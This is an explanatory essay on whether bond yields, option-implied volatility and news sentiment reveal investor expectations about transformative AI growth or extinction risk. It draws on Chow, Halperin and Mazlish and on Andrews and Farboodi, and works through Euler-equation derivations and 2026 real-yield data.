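# Does AI risk show up in asset prices? Evidence from long-term real rates, option-implied volatility and news sentiment

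## What would it mean for a price to contain AI risk?

The price of a financial asset depends on what buyers and sellers expect to happen before it pays out, so economists use prices to infer expectations. For instance, they estimate expected inflation from bond prices and expected stock market turbulence from option prices. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some have used this method to study expectations about transformative AI, which *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or through existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally final catastrophe). An investor who expected either outcome within a few decades would have reason to save, borrow and hedge differently today. If enough investors did so, prices would move, including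 those of assets unrelated to AI companies.

### Bond yields

A bond is a promise to pay set sums on set dates. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment. Suppose one will pay $100 of today's purchasing power in 30 years. At a yield of 2%, its price today is 100 / 1.02^30, or about $55. If demand pushes the price up to just under $57, the yield falls to 1.9%. That fall of ten basis points (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points) corresponds to a gain of about 3% on the bond for its holder.

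A bond's price and yield always move in opposite directions. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a plain-language account of early results by Andrews and Farboodi, makes the easy mistake of saying that bond prices fell along with yields on occasions when prices in fact rose.

The bond in the example pays in purchasing power, so its 2% yield is real, meaning that it is measured after inflation. Most US government bonds, or Treasuries, pay dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation, so their yields are nominal. The government also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page, the principal rises and falls with consumer prices, the holder receives a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal every six months, and the final repayment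 is never less than the original principal. Because TIPS make these half-yearly payments, unlike the bond in the example, Andrews and Farboodi use zero-coupon yields that the Federal Reserve estimates from market prices.

The gap between the yields on a nominal Treasury and a TIPS of the same maturity is called breakeven inflation, because it is the inflation rate at which the two bonds would earn the same. The FRED Blog's *Measuring expected inflation with breakevens* gives an example in which the 5-year Treasury yields 1.35% and the 5-year TIPS yields –1.65%, so breakeven inflation is 3%.

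The gap between nominal and TIPS yields is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. Holders of nominal bonds want extra yield for the risk of unexpected inflation, and holders of TIPS want extra yield because TIPS are harder to sell quickly. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring Market Based Inflation Expectations* (2021) describes both premiums, and *The Persistent Compression of the Breakeven Inflation Curve*, from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, gives a similar warning. The liquidity premium has at times been large. In 2008, Federal Reserve economists D'Amico, Kim and Wei estimated that it had been about one percentage point until shortly before they wrote. A TIPS yield therefore includes a liquidity premium as well as the real interest rate, which matters when the movements being studied are about ten basis points.

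The yield curve plots bond yields against maturity. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a downward slope means that investors expect rates to fall, typically because they foresee a recession. For AI, the curve is useful mainly for estimating when investors expect a boom or catastrophe. If they expect one in the 2040s, it should affect the yield on a 30-year bond far more than the yield on a bond that matures in 2028.

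Long yields also include a term premium. An investor with ten years to wait can buy a 10-year bond, or buy a 1-year bond and roll it over nine times. The term premium is the extra return she requires for choosing the long bond. It can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with technology. The 10-year premium estimated in the FRED Blog's *The term premium* rose from 0.05% before the Federal Reserve's September 2024 meeting to more than 0.8% in January 2025. A long yield is the sum of expected short rates and the term premium, and Ramaswamy, Searls and colleagues (2026), in *Term Funding Premium*, point out that investors can observe only the sum. When they wrote in April 2026, two standard models put the 10-year premium at about 0.70% and 0.65%. They also argue that part of this premium compensates investors for tying up their money, whatever interest rates do.

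### The worth of a future dollar

Investors do not value all future dollars alike. A dollar that arrives in a depression, when incomes are low, is worth more to its owner than a dollar that arrives in a boom. The stochastic discount factor is the weight that prices give to a payment in each possible future, high where an extra dollar is worth most. If an asset makes one payment, Y, in h years' time, its price today is

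price = E[M × Y]

where M is the stochastic discount factor and E stands for the average over all possible futures, each counted by its probability. A safe bond pays one unit whatever happens, so Y is always 1 and the price is simply E[M]. For the 30-year bond above, E[M] is about 0.55. The yield is the same quantity put as an annual rate, E[M]^(–1/h) – 1.

This is why the research concentrates on government bonds. The price of a safe bond can change only through M, that is, through what investors believe about the world in which the payment will arrive. A share price also depends on expected profits. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows why this makes share prices hard to interpret. The paper distinguishes aligned transformative AI, which raises world economic growth above 30% a year, from unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.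 The prospect of unaligned AI should lower share prices. The prospect of aligned AI raises expected profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, and the second effect may outweigh the first. A rising stock market is therefore compatible with several different beliefs about AI.

### Extinction, disruption and investment losses

"AI risk" can mean human extinction, an economic upheaval that investors survive, or losses on AI investments. These need to be considered separately because they do not push prices in the same direction.

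Human investors place no value on a payment due after human extinction, so M is zero in those futures, as Andrews and Farboodi note. Suppose investors give extinction within 30 years a probability of 10% and value money in all other futures as before. The bond that cost $55 now costs a little under $50, and its yield rises from 2% to about 2.4%. (The 10% is illustrative, though it matches the median answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite. That question asked about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from human-level AI.) The price depends on whether the payment is worth anything to whoever holds the bond. A takeover that left people alive but voided their claims would therefore have the same effect as extinction, and so would an economy so abundant that nobody had any use for another dollar. This means we cannot tell from a price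 alone whether investors expect catastrophe or abundance.

Disruption that investors survive has the opposite effect, raising the bond's price. In the MIT Sloan article, Farboodi describes one version, in which AI displaces workers, total consumption fails to grow and inequality rises, though she adds that she and Andrews have no specific evidence for it. The government bond would still pay in such a world, to people who badly need the money. If this outcome has a 10% probability and a dollar in it is worth twice what it is worth otherwise, the same bond rises to about $61 and its yield drops to roughly 1.7%. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls even as AI accelerates growth.

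The two fears can cancel out in the bond's price. On these numbers, an investor who gave extinction and the slump a 10% chance each would pay $55 for the bond, the same as if she had never heard of AI. An ordinary yield is therefore weak evidence that investors aren't worried about AI.

Andrews and Farboodi derive one test for extinction risk in asset prices. A higher chance of extinction before a given date lowers the price of every asset that pays on that date by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of those prices stays the same. If the price of a nominal Treasury moves relative to that of a TIPS due on the same day, a change in the odds of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. But an unchanged ratio does not prove that extinction risk moved the prices.

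Losses on AI investments are a separate risk. An investor may fear that data centres will never earn back their cost because she expects the technology to disappoint, while seeing no risk of extinction or mass unemployment. That fear should mainly affect the prices of technology shares and options on them. It affects government bonds only indirectly, for example if investors sell shares to buy Treasuries.

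Option prices provide a second kind of evidence. The VIX, published by the exchange operator Cboe, is a continuously updated estimate of the volatility that the market expects in the S&P 500 share index over the next 30 days. It is calculated from S&P 500 options with between 23 and 37 days left to run, according to Cboe's *VIX fact sheet*.

That horizon limits what the VIX can reflect. It could in principle reflect fear of a crash in AI shares, or of an economic disruption close enough to move share prices within the month. It can hardly reflect the risk of extinction, because few people expect extinction within a month and because an option, like a bond, is worthless if it pays out after everyone is dead. At most, it could reflect market volatility caused by traders becoming more afraid of extinction.

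The third kind of evidence is a news-sentiment index, a daily score of how positive or negative news articles are. Andrews and Farboodi use the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's index, which summarises the economic sentiment of articles from a variety of sources.

A news sentiment index is not strictly a price, and journalists don't lose money when the tone of their articles proves wrong. The index can respond to any danger that reporters write about, over any time horizon. But an index of economic sentiment is more likely to pick up layoffs and falling share prices than a warning about extinction, unless the warning affects the tone of economic coverage.

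### The level of a price and its change

How much we can learn from any of these measures depends partly on whether the efficient market hypothesis holds, meaning that prices already reflect available information. If it does, the level of a price is a forecast that a reader of public news should not expect to improve on. Chow and colleagues propose using the level of long-term real interest rates to forecast transformative AI, on the condition that markets aggregate information efficiently. In the January 2023 post from which their paper grew, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. We cannot tell which is true from the level of rates alone. That level also reflects the term premium, the illiquidity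 premium and anything else that affects saving and borrowing, so anyone who wants to infer a belief about AI from it must first estimate what the rate would have been without that belief.

The alternative is an event study, which takes a set of dates on which relevant information arrived, measures the price change around each, and compares the average with price changes around other dates. The slow influences on interest rates hardly move over a few days or weeks, so most of them drop out of the comparison. The remaining difference is approximately the revision in the expected value of M. Andrews and Farboodi apply this method to the release dates of major AI models.

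One weakness of this method is that the price change also reflects everything else that happened between the two measurements, such as a bank failure, an inflation figure or a central banker's speech. Averaging over many dates solves this only if no other important news systematically coincides with AI releases. It is also unclear when the news reaches the market. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and a price may start to move when the first outsiders see a model. Starting the measurement well before the release captures more of any early movement, but also more unrelated news.

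Event studies are also limited because only surprises move prices in an efficient market. If investors were already convinced that AI would transform the economy by 2040, a model that performed as they expected would leave yields unchanged, and an event study would find nothing. Good and bad surprises can also cancel out in the average. Even when yields do move, the size of the move is weak evidence of how strongly investors held the belief beforehand. In the example of the 30-year bond, the price falls by 55 cents whether the probability of extinction rises from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 31%.

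## Why should AI growth or AI catastrophe raise long-term real rates?

People save mainly to move spending from years when they are well off to years when they expect to need the money more. In their January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting either explosive growth or extinction from AI weakens this motive. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years would rather spend now, while she is poorer, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then has no reason to save for that time. In both cases people want to lend less and borrow more, so the real interest rate rises until the supply of loans matches demand again.

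Chow and colleagues note that a 20-year rate should rise whether growth accelerates before advanced AI arrives or only afterwards, as long as consumption becomes high within those 20 years.

### Deriving the interest rate

Suppose an investor consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. She is deciding whether to lend one more unit of goods at a safe real rate r. Giving up the unit costs her u′(C₀), her marginal utility, which is the extra satisfaction she would get from consuming it. Next year she receives e^r units in return (r is a continuously compounded rate, which simplifies the algebra and hardly changes the numbers at ordinary rates). Each of those units will be worth u′(C₁) to her. She discounts that value by a factor e^(–ρ) because she is impatient, and by a further factor e^(–δ) because there is a chance, δ a year, of an event after which payments are worthless. If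 she already saves as much as she wants to, the cost and benefit of lending the last unit are equal:

u′(C₀) = e^r × e^(–ρ) × e^(–δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

Economists call this the Euler equation. In it, the stochastic discount factor M equals e^(–ρ) × u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) in futures where the event hasn't happened and zero in futures where it has.

To get from here to a formula for r, economists usually assume that marginal utility equals C^(–γ), where γ is risk aversion. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to her. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. Let x be the growth of log consumption, ln(C₁/C₀). Dividing the Euler equation by u′(C₀) gives

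1 = e^(r – ρ – δ) × E[e^(–γx)]

If x has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals e^(–γμ + ½γ²σ²). Substituting that and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + δ + γμ – ½γ²σ²

Chow and colleagues reach the same formula in different symbols, with δ included in ρ. They use the inverse of γ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. They put the usual range for this elasticity at 0.2 to 2, which corresponds to a γ of 0.5 to 5. Without uncertainty, the last term disappears, leaving the Ramsey rule.

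Expected growth raises the real rate through the term γμ. In Chow and colleagues' example, impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and everyone knows the growth rate in advance. When growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, the real rate rises from 3% to 31%. No real rate in their historical data exceeded 5%.

Extinction risk enters through δ, so an extra 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to r, regardless of γ. Growth and extinction risk both raise r because they make a future dollar worth less on average, since an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich from a boom and nobody would be left to spend it after extinction.

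Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers r. An extra dollar is worth most in bad years, so an investor who becomes less sure about her future income saves more as a precaution, even if her average forecast is unchanged. In ordinary times the effect is small. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 2% in annual consumption growth, it lowers r by 0.08 percentage points. At a standard deviation of 10%, it would lower r by 2 percentage points, enough to offset an extra percentage point of expected growth.

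Chow and colleagues accept that news about AI could raise growth forecasts and still lower interest rates. This can happen only if the news lowers consumption in some possible futures, because news that raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none must raise rates.

The kind of uncertainty also matters for long bonds. Good and bad years partly offset each other, so the effect of year-to-year fluctuations on the annual yield is about the same for a 10-year bond as for a 30-year one. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate is different, because if the economy turns out to be on a slow path, it falls further behind every year. Andrews and Farboodi derive a formula for the return between the year k in which AI begins to affect long-run growth and a later year h:

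log forward yield = –log β – log(1 – δ) + γμ – ½γ²(h – k)σ² + a term for everything unrelated to AI

Here β measures patience, so –log β corresponds to ρ. σ² is the variance of investors' beliefs about the long-run growth rate. The variance term now grows with the horizon. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of one percentage point, it lowers the annual yield by 0.2 points at a ten-year horizon and by 0.6 points at 30 years.

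A change in δ or μ, by contrast, moves the forward yield by the same amount at every horizon after k. In principle, the curve can therefore distinguish a rise in uncertainty, which tilts it, from a fall in expected growth, which shifts all of it. The derivation assumes that AI's effect on growth is independent of the date of any catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi themselves doubt this, since more capable AI might bring both faster growth and an earlier catastrophe.

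### From a probability to a yield

Suppose investors come to believe that there is a probability p of extinction before a bond matures in h years, and change no other belief. The bond's price falls to (1 – p) times what it was, and its continuously compounded yield rises by

–ln(1 – p) / h

For p = 10% and h = 30, this is 0.105/30, or about 0.35 percentage points. For p = 50%, it is 0.693/30, or about 2.3 points. The table shows how the effect depends on timing. "Evenly" means the annual risk is constant over the period given.

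| Belief about extinction | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 20-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, evenly over 30 years | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10%, all in the first 10 years | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 10%, all in the last 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50%, evenly over 30 years | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The 30-year yield is the same in all three 10% cases because the holder of a 30-year bond only cares whether anyone is there to collect the payment. But if investors expect the danger within a decade, the 10-year yield should rise three times as much as the 30-year yield.

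These effects are small for such an extreme belief. A 10% chance that everyone dies within 30 years would raise the 30-year yield by less than half as much as the FRED Blog estimates the term premium added to the 10-year yield between September 2024 and January 2025.

A chance of abundance has nearly the same effect as a chance of extinction. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year for the last ten of the next 30 years, and otherwise expect a steady 2%. The boom would make consumption in year 30 about 11 times as high as it would otherwise be, so with γ = 1 a dollar would be worth about an eleventh as much. The price of the 30-year bond falls by about 9%, and its yield rises by about 0.32 points. An even bigger boom would add little, because the value of a future dollar can't fall below zero. A 10% chance of abundance can therefore add at most 0.35 points, which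 is what a 10% chance of extinction adds.

This is far from an interest rate of 31%, which would require near certainty that explosive growth was about to begin. The formula for r also fails in this example. The possible boom raises average growth by about 0.8 points a year, so the γμ term would add 0.8 points to the yield, but the variance term would subtract about 0.9, and the formula would wrongly predict a slight fall. This happens because the formula assumes a normal distribution, in which good and bad surprises are equally likely, whereas here all the uncertainty is on the upside. For a small chance of a huge change, it's safer to average M over the possible futures directly.

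### Why extinction cancels from a ratio of prices

Consider two assets that make payments Y and Y′ on the same date. Futures in which M is zero contribute nothing to either price. Each price is therefore the probability that M is above zero, multiplied by the average value of the payment in the futures where it is. That probability is the same for both assets, so it cancels when we divide one price by the other. The result is the identity behind Andrews and Farboodi's test for extinction risk:

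E[M × Y] / E[M × Y′] = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

The vertical bar means that the average covers only futures in which M is above zero.

The inflation-protected 30-year bond from the earlier example costs $55.21. A nominal bond that pays $100 in cash on the same day costs $28.28. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the prices to $49.69 and $25.45. Both yields rise by more than a third of a percentage point, but the first bond still costs 1.95 times as much as the second, so breakeven inflation barely moves. An analyst who watched only breakeven inflation would miss even a large rise in extinction risk.

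The cancellation works only for payments due on the same date. The ratio of a 10-year price to a 30-year price changes when investors expect extinction between those dates, so the shape of the yield curve reflects when they expect it.

The ratio can still move, even though the probability of extinction cancels, if investors think extinction is most likely in worlds where AI advances quickly and expect inflation to differ in those worlds. A higher risk of extinction then also changes the inflation they expect if humanity survives.

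By the same logic, extinction differs from the "rare disasters", such as depressions and wars, that economists have long studied. Those disasters hurt shares more than safe bonds, which may help to explain why shares have earned higher average returns. Extinction would make both worthless. As Chow and colleagues point out, it therefore can't explain the higher return on shares, and we can learn little from research on rare disasters about how markets would price extinction.

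### How much depends on the model

The derivation above treats the economy as one household. Real households differ, and most cannot insure themselves against losing a job, so they save more than the formula implies. Chow and colleagues review models that include this extra saving. In the benchmark case, taken from Iván Werning, it lowers the interest rate, but an additional point of expected growth still raises the rate by as much as before. They reach a similar conclusion for models in which older generations die and younger ones replace them. The relationship between growth and the interest rate becomes more complicated when individual income risks change with the state of the economy, as they might if AI replaced many workers.

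AI might enrich only a few people and leave everyone else with as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues argue that rates would still rise, because asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the few who expected to become very rich would have the most influence on the interest rate. They add that an economy can't grow at 30% a year without broad benefits. This second argument seems weaker, because fast growth in total output doesn't determine who receives it.

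*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that inequality could itself push rates up. In its model, automation transfers income from workers to whoever controls AI systems, and a household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Households therefore compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially during that period. A later model by the same economist, which Marginal Revolution reported, has the opposite result.

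The effect of growth could also disappear if people value an extra dollar as much after the boom as before it. This could happen if they care only about how much they consume relative to others, because a boom that lifted everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied and give them no reason to save less today. Another possibility, from work by Philip Trammell, is that a stream of new products keeps extra spending valuable however rich people become. In both cases, according to Chow and colleagues, the prospect of abundance wouldn't affect interest rates, but the prospect of extinction would still raise them. Neither outcome would affect rates if nobody foresaw it, but rates would still move if traders in financial markets did, even if households were entirely short-sighted.

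### Evidence on growth and interest rates

The prediction about growth is testable because growth forecasts vary between countries and over time. In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues compared 10-year real interest rates with the growth that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a survey firm, and covered GDP and consumption in 89 countries over about 30 years.

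They measured real rates in two ways. For 14 countries, including the US, UK, Japan and Brazil, they used the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the wider group, they subtracted the inflation that forecasters expected over the next decade from nominal yields. They then corrected both measures for the risk of government default, using the price of default insurance, which they had for 62 countries.

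The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points higher the real rate is when expected growth is one point higher. The last three rows compare changes in the two variables instead of their levels.

| | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, consumption growth | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, GDP growth |
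|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All the estimates are positive, and all are statistically significant at the 5% level except one (0.28), which is significant at the 10% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates from changes more than those from levels, because their correction for default risk makes the level of a country's real rate imprecise. The estimates from changes average 0.53.

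If the theory is right and nothing else interferes, this number estimates γ. It is near the bottom of the usual range and about half the value used in the 31% example. Errors in measuring growth expectations would bias it downwards, so the true response may be stronger. But expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in real-rate changes, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that much else must affect them.

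The changes in the data are also far smaller than the one transformative AI would bring. To limit the influence of outliers, the main regressions leave out cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though the authors report that the signs of the coefficients stay the same when these cases are included. Explosive growth would be a change of 28 percentage points, more than 50 times as large as any in the main sample. The estimates support the direction of the theory, but there is no evidence that the relationship stays linear over a change that large.

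The regressions also don't show that growth expectations cause rates to rise. A financial crisis, for instance, can make forecasters more pessimistic while the central bank cuts rates for its own reasons. Chow and colleagues planned to test for causation using changes in growth expectations that follow announcements of new patents, but in the November 2023 version they marked that part as in progress. The abstract still described the relationship as causal, and so did the abstract of a December 2024 version, as reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi describe the findings of the June 2026 version more cautiously, as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

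Chow and colleagues plotted the real rate at the end of each year against realised GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, with data beginning in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US. Higher rates preceded faster growth, but the periods overlap heavily. The data end in 2022, so a 20-year period can start no later than 2002, and the US contributes only a handful of nearly identical periods at that horizon. Chow and colleagues also note that populations aged and grew more slowly over these decades, which could have affected both interest rates and GDP growth.

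### Why earlier studies found weaker links

Several earlier studies found only a modest, or even negative, relationship between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attribute much of this to how researchers measured real rates. Most historical bonds are nominal, so researchers had to estimate investors' inflation expectations, usually by extrapolating from past inflation. These estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling. A simple extrapolation would have predicted about 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. On the average estimate above, that one-percentage-point error is as large as the effect of a two-point change in expected growth.

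Default risk creates a similar problem in long historical series. Paul Schmelzing's estimates of real rates over several centuries rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars. Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders were worried about whether governments would repay them, and that the safe real rate rose much less.

Earlier studies also often used short-term rates. When a central bank raises its rate to fight inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive and growth slows for a year or two. A study of short-term rates may therefore find that high rates go with low growth, even if expectations of faster long-run growth raise long-term rates.

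Better measurement probably explains part of the difference, but the new results also depend on which bonds are used. In the comparison of levels, the estimate from inflation-linked bonds is about three times the estimate from nominal yields, even though both use forecasters' expectations of growth. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to noise, since emerging economies make up more of the larger nominal sample, and inflation and default risk are harder to measure there. The relationship might also be weaker in those countries.

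### Evidence on the risk of death

In theory, the prediction about extinction is more robust than the one about growth, since it holds even in models where growth has no effect, but there is much less evidence for it. Chow and colleagues searched the literature for studies of existential risk and real interest rates and found essentially none. Their best substitute was research on individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner than they expected.

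Two of these studies took place in Malawi. Baranov and Kohler found that people saved more and spent more on education where a new AIDS treatment had raised life expectancy. Ciancio and colleagues gave accurate information to people who had underestimated how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, and found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

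These results support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. They don't show that interest rates would rise, because one person's decision to save less has no noticeable effect on the market. Expecting extinction could also reduce saving more than expecting to die young does, because a person who expects to die young may still save for her children, while someone who expects everyone to die has no heirs to provide for.

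Surveys from the Cold War come closer to measuring a shared danger, though a nuclear war would have left survivors. They are hard to interpret, partly because Chow and colleagues have given conflicting accounts of them. In the 2023 post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. But in the paper, they wrote that a higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate in US data and a lower one in a comparison of 19 rich countries.

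## What does the present level of real rates imply?

The 30-year TIPS yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. That month, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took low real rates as a sign that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years.

The yield has since more than doubled. On 23 November 2026 it was 3.19%, compared with 2.78% for the 10-year yield and 2.58% for the 5-year, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck. The 20-year yield is slightly below the 30-year; the Federal Reserve put it at 3.14% on a day in late 2026 when the 30-year yield was 3.28%. By 2 December the 10-year yield had reached 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

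These yields are high by recent standards. An auction of 30-year TIPS in August 2026 produced the highest real yield in nearly 25 years (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). They are not unprecedented, though, since the 10-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, during the dot-com boom.

Halperin didn't change his mind as rates rose. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, he gave that morning's 30-year real rate as 2.75%. He said this was within historical norms and far from what it would be if markets shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

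If low rates were evidence against transformative AI in 2023, the rise since then might look like evidence for it. Suppose the whole increase in the 30-year yield came from a new belief that payments due in 30 years may be worthless, because of either extinction or extreme abundance. By the formula in the previous section, investors would have to give this a probability of about 40%. If the belief accounted for only a fifth of the increase, the probability would be about 10%. (Both figures treat the TIPS as a zero-coupon bond.)

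But the 30-year yield rose by just as much, from –0.08% to 1.71%, between March and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. So rates can move this far for reasons other than AI.

### What else sets the level

A long yield depends partly on the short-term rates that investors expect the central bank to set. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by 0.75 percentage points in late 2025, then raised it to a range of 3.75% to 4% in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*. In late November, markets put the chance of another quarter-point rise in December at about 95%. But temporary rises have little effect on a 30-year yield. If investors expect short rates to be one point higher for five years and then return to normal, the 30-year yield rises by about 0.17 points. For it to rise much more, investors must expect higher rates to last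 or demand a larger term premium.

Inflation affects TIPS yields mainly through the central bank's response, because TIPS payments already rise with prices. US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), another aktiencheck article. Yet at the auction of 10-year TIPS on 19 November, breakeven inflation was only 2.15%, the lowest at any such auction since January 2021. Enna considered this a very unlikely forecast and attributed it to that week's market turbulence. If investors expected inflation of 2.5%, the 0.35-point difference could be extra yield they demanded for holding TIPS. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add the same amount to yields.

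Public borrowing also raises real rates, because governments compete with other borrowers for savings. The OECD predicted that governments would issue a record $18 trillion of bonds in 2026, according to Head Topics' *JPMorgan Analyst Predicts Bond Yields Stuck High Until AI Debt Surge Ends*. Central banks have been reducing the bond holdings they built up during past crises, so private investors have had to hold more. That can raise the term premium, which was 0.65 to 0.70 percentage points on 10-year Treasuries in April 2026 by the two models' estimates mentioned earlier. Demand for safe assets lowers real rates. In November 2026, investors bought government bonds as share prices fell on doubts about whether the AI boom could last.

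*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that the rise in the 10-year Treasury yield between February and September 2026 came mostly from the TIPS yield, so breakeven inflation changed comparatively little. Either a higher chance of extinction or larger government deficits would produce this pattern.

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimated that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, and considered inflation and government deficits the largest causes, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. They attributed roughly 70% of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and growth, and about 25% to corporate borrowing for AI.

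The 10-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 2026. If these proportions applied to that rise, AI would account for 0.2 points (0.14 from growth expectations and 0.05 from borrowing) and everything else for 0.8. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on a model of what yields would have been without AI.

Even if the 0.14-point figure were exactly right, it would not show what investors believed, because different beliefs could produce it. At the average response that Chow and colleagues estimated, it corresponds to about a quarter of a percentage point of extra annual growth over the decade, but it also corresponds to a 1.4% chance of extinction within ten years.

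### How data centres raise rates

AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the economy. If many companies think new data centres will earn more than the cost of borrowing to build them, they will want to borrow more than savers will lend at the current rate. The rate then rises until households save more or other borrowers give up their plans. Lenders don't need an opinion about AI, as long as they trust the companies to repay.

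This is consistent with the Euler equation. Households that lend more spend less now and more later, which raises their expected consumption growth, but the increase can be ordinary in size. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this demand for capital was probably raising rates already, and mentioned Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion, equal to about 14% of all private fixed investment in the US, though some of the spending takes place abroad.

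Borrowing for AI also affects long-term Treasuries more directly. Campbell (2026), in *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed*, reported that these Treasuries faced more competition as technology firms relied more on debt. Merrill's strategists counted nearly $280 billion of AI-related debt issued by the largest technology companies in 2026, up to 9 September. Many of these companies have high credit ratings and sell long-term bonds to the same insurers and pension funds that buy Treasuries. If those investors want a higher return for holding more long-term debt, the term premium rises. This makes it harder to infer from the yield curve when investors expect a boom or catastrophe, because a glut of 30-year bonds can raise the 30-year yield relative to the 10-year, just as expecting either event in the 2040s would.

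Robin Brooks doubts that AI investment is the main cause of rising yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he argues that US data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit. He adds that the AI explanation is popular in Washington because it draws attention away from the deficit.

The figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) give his view some support. In the first quarter of 2025, private fixed investment grew at an annual rate of 7.1%. Information technology contributed 7.6 percentage points, so other investment shrank slightly, as it did in the next two quarters. Total demand for capital grew less than the technology companies' budgets alone would suggest.

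However, spending on housing and other buildings fell during these quarters, which is also what we would expect if AI companies had bid up the cost of borrowing for everyone else. Government deficits could have had the same effect, and we can't tell from the fall in construction which of the two was responsible.

AI may also lower rates. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a lecture given at the Bank of England in June, describes two opposing effects on the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Investment in AI pushes it up, but workers who fear losing their jobs save more, which pushes it down.

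### Have bond markets begun to price AI?

Several analysts argued in 2026 that hopes of an AI productivity boom had helped raise long-term yields. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that such hopes might partly explain the rise (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Reuters). ING goes further. It estimates that they account for most of AI's effect on yields, and it regards that part of the rise as good news.

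Others emphasised spending. Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, argued in October that AI investment, federal deficits, the retirement of the baby boomers and tighter immigration policy were raising the neutral rate. It noted that the 10-year TIPS yield had averaged 1.9% since 2023, up from 0.4% before. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told a House committee that the AI investment boom was a major source of price pressure. If so, AI raises yields partly because investors expect the central bank to respond to the inflation that AI causes.

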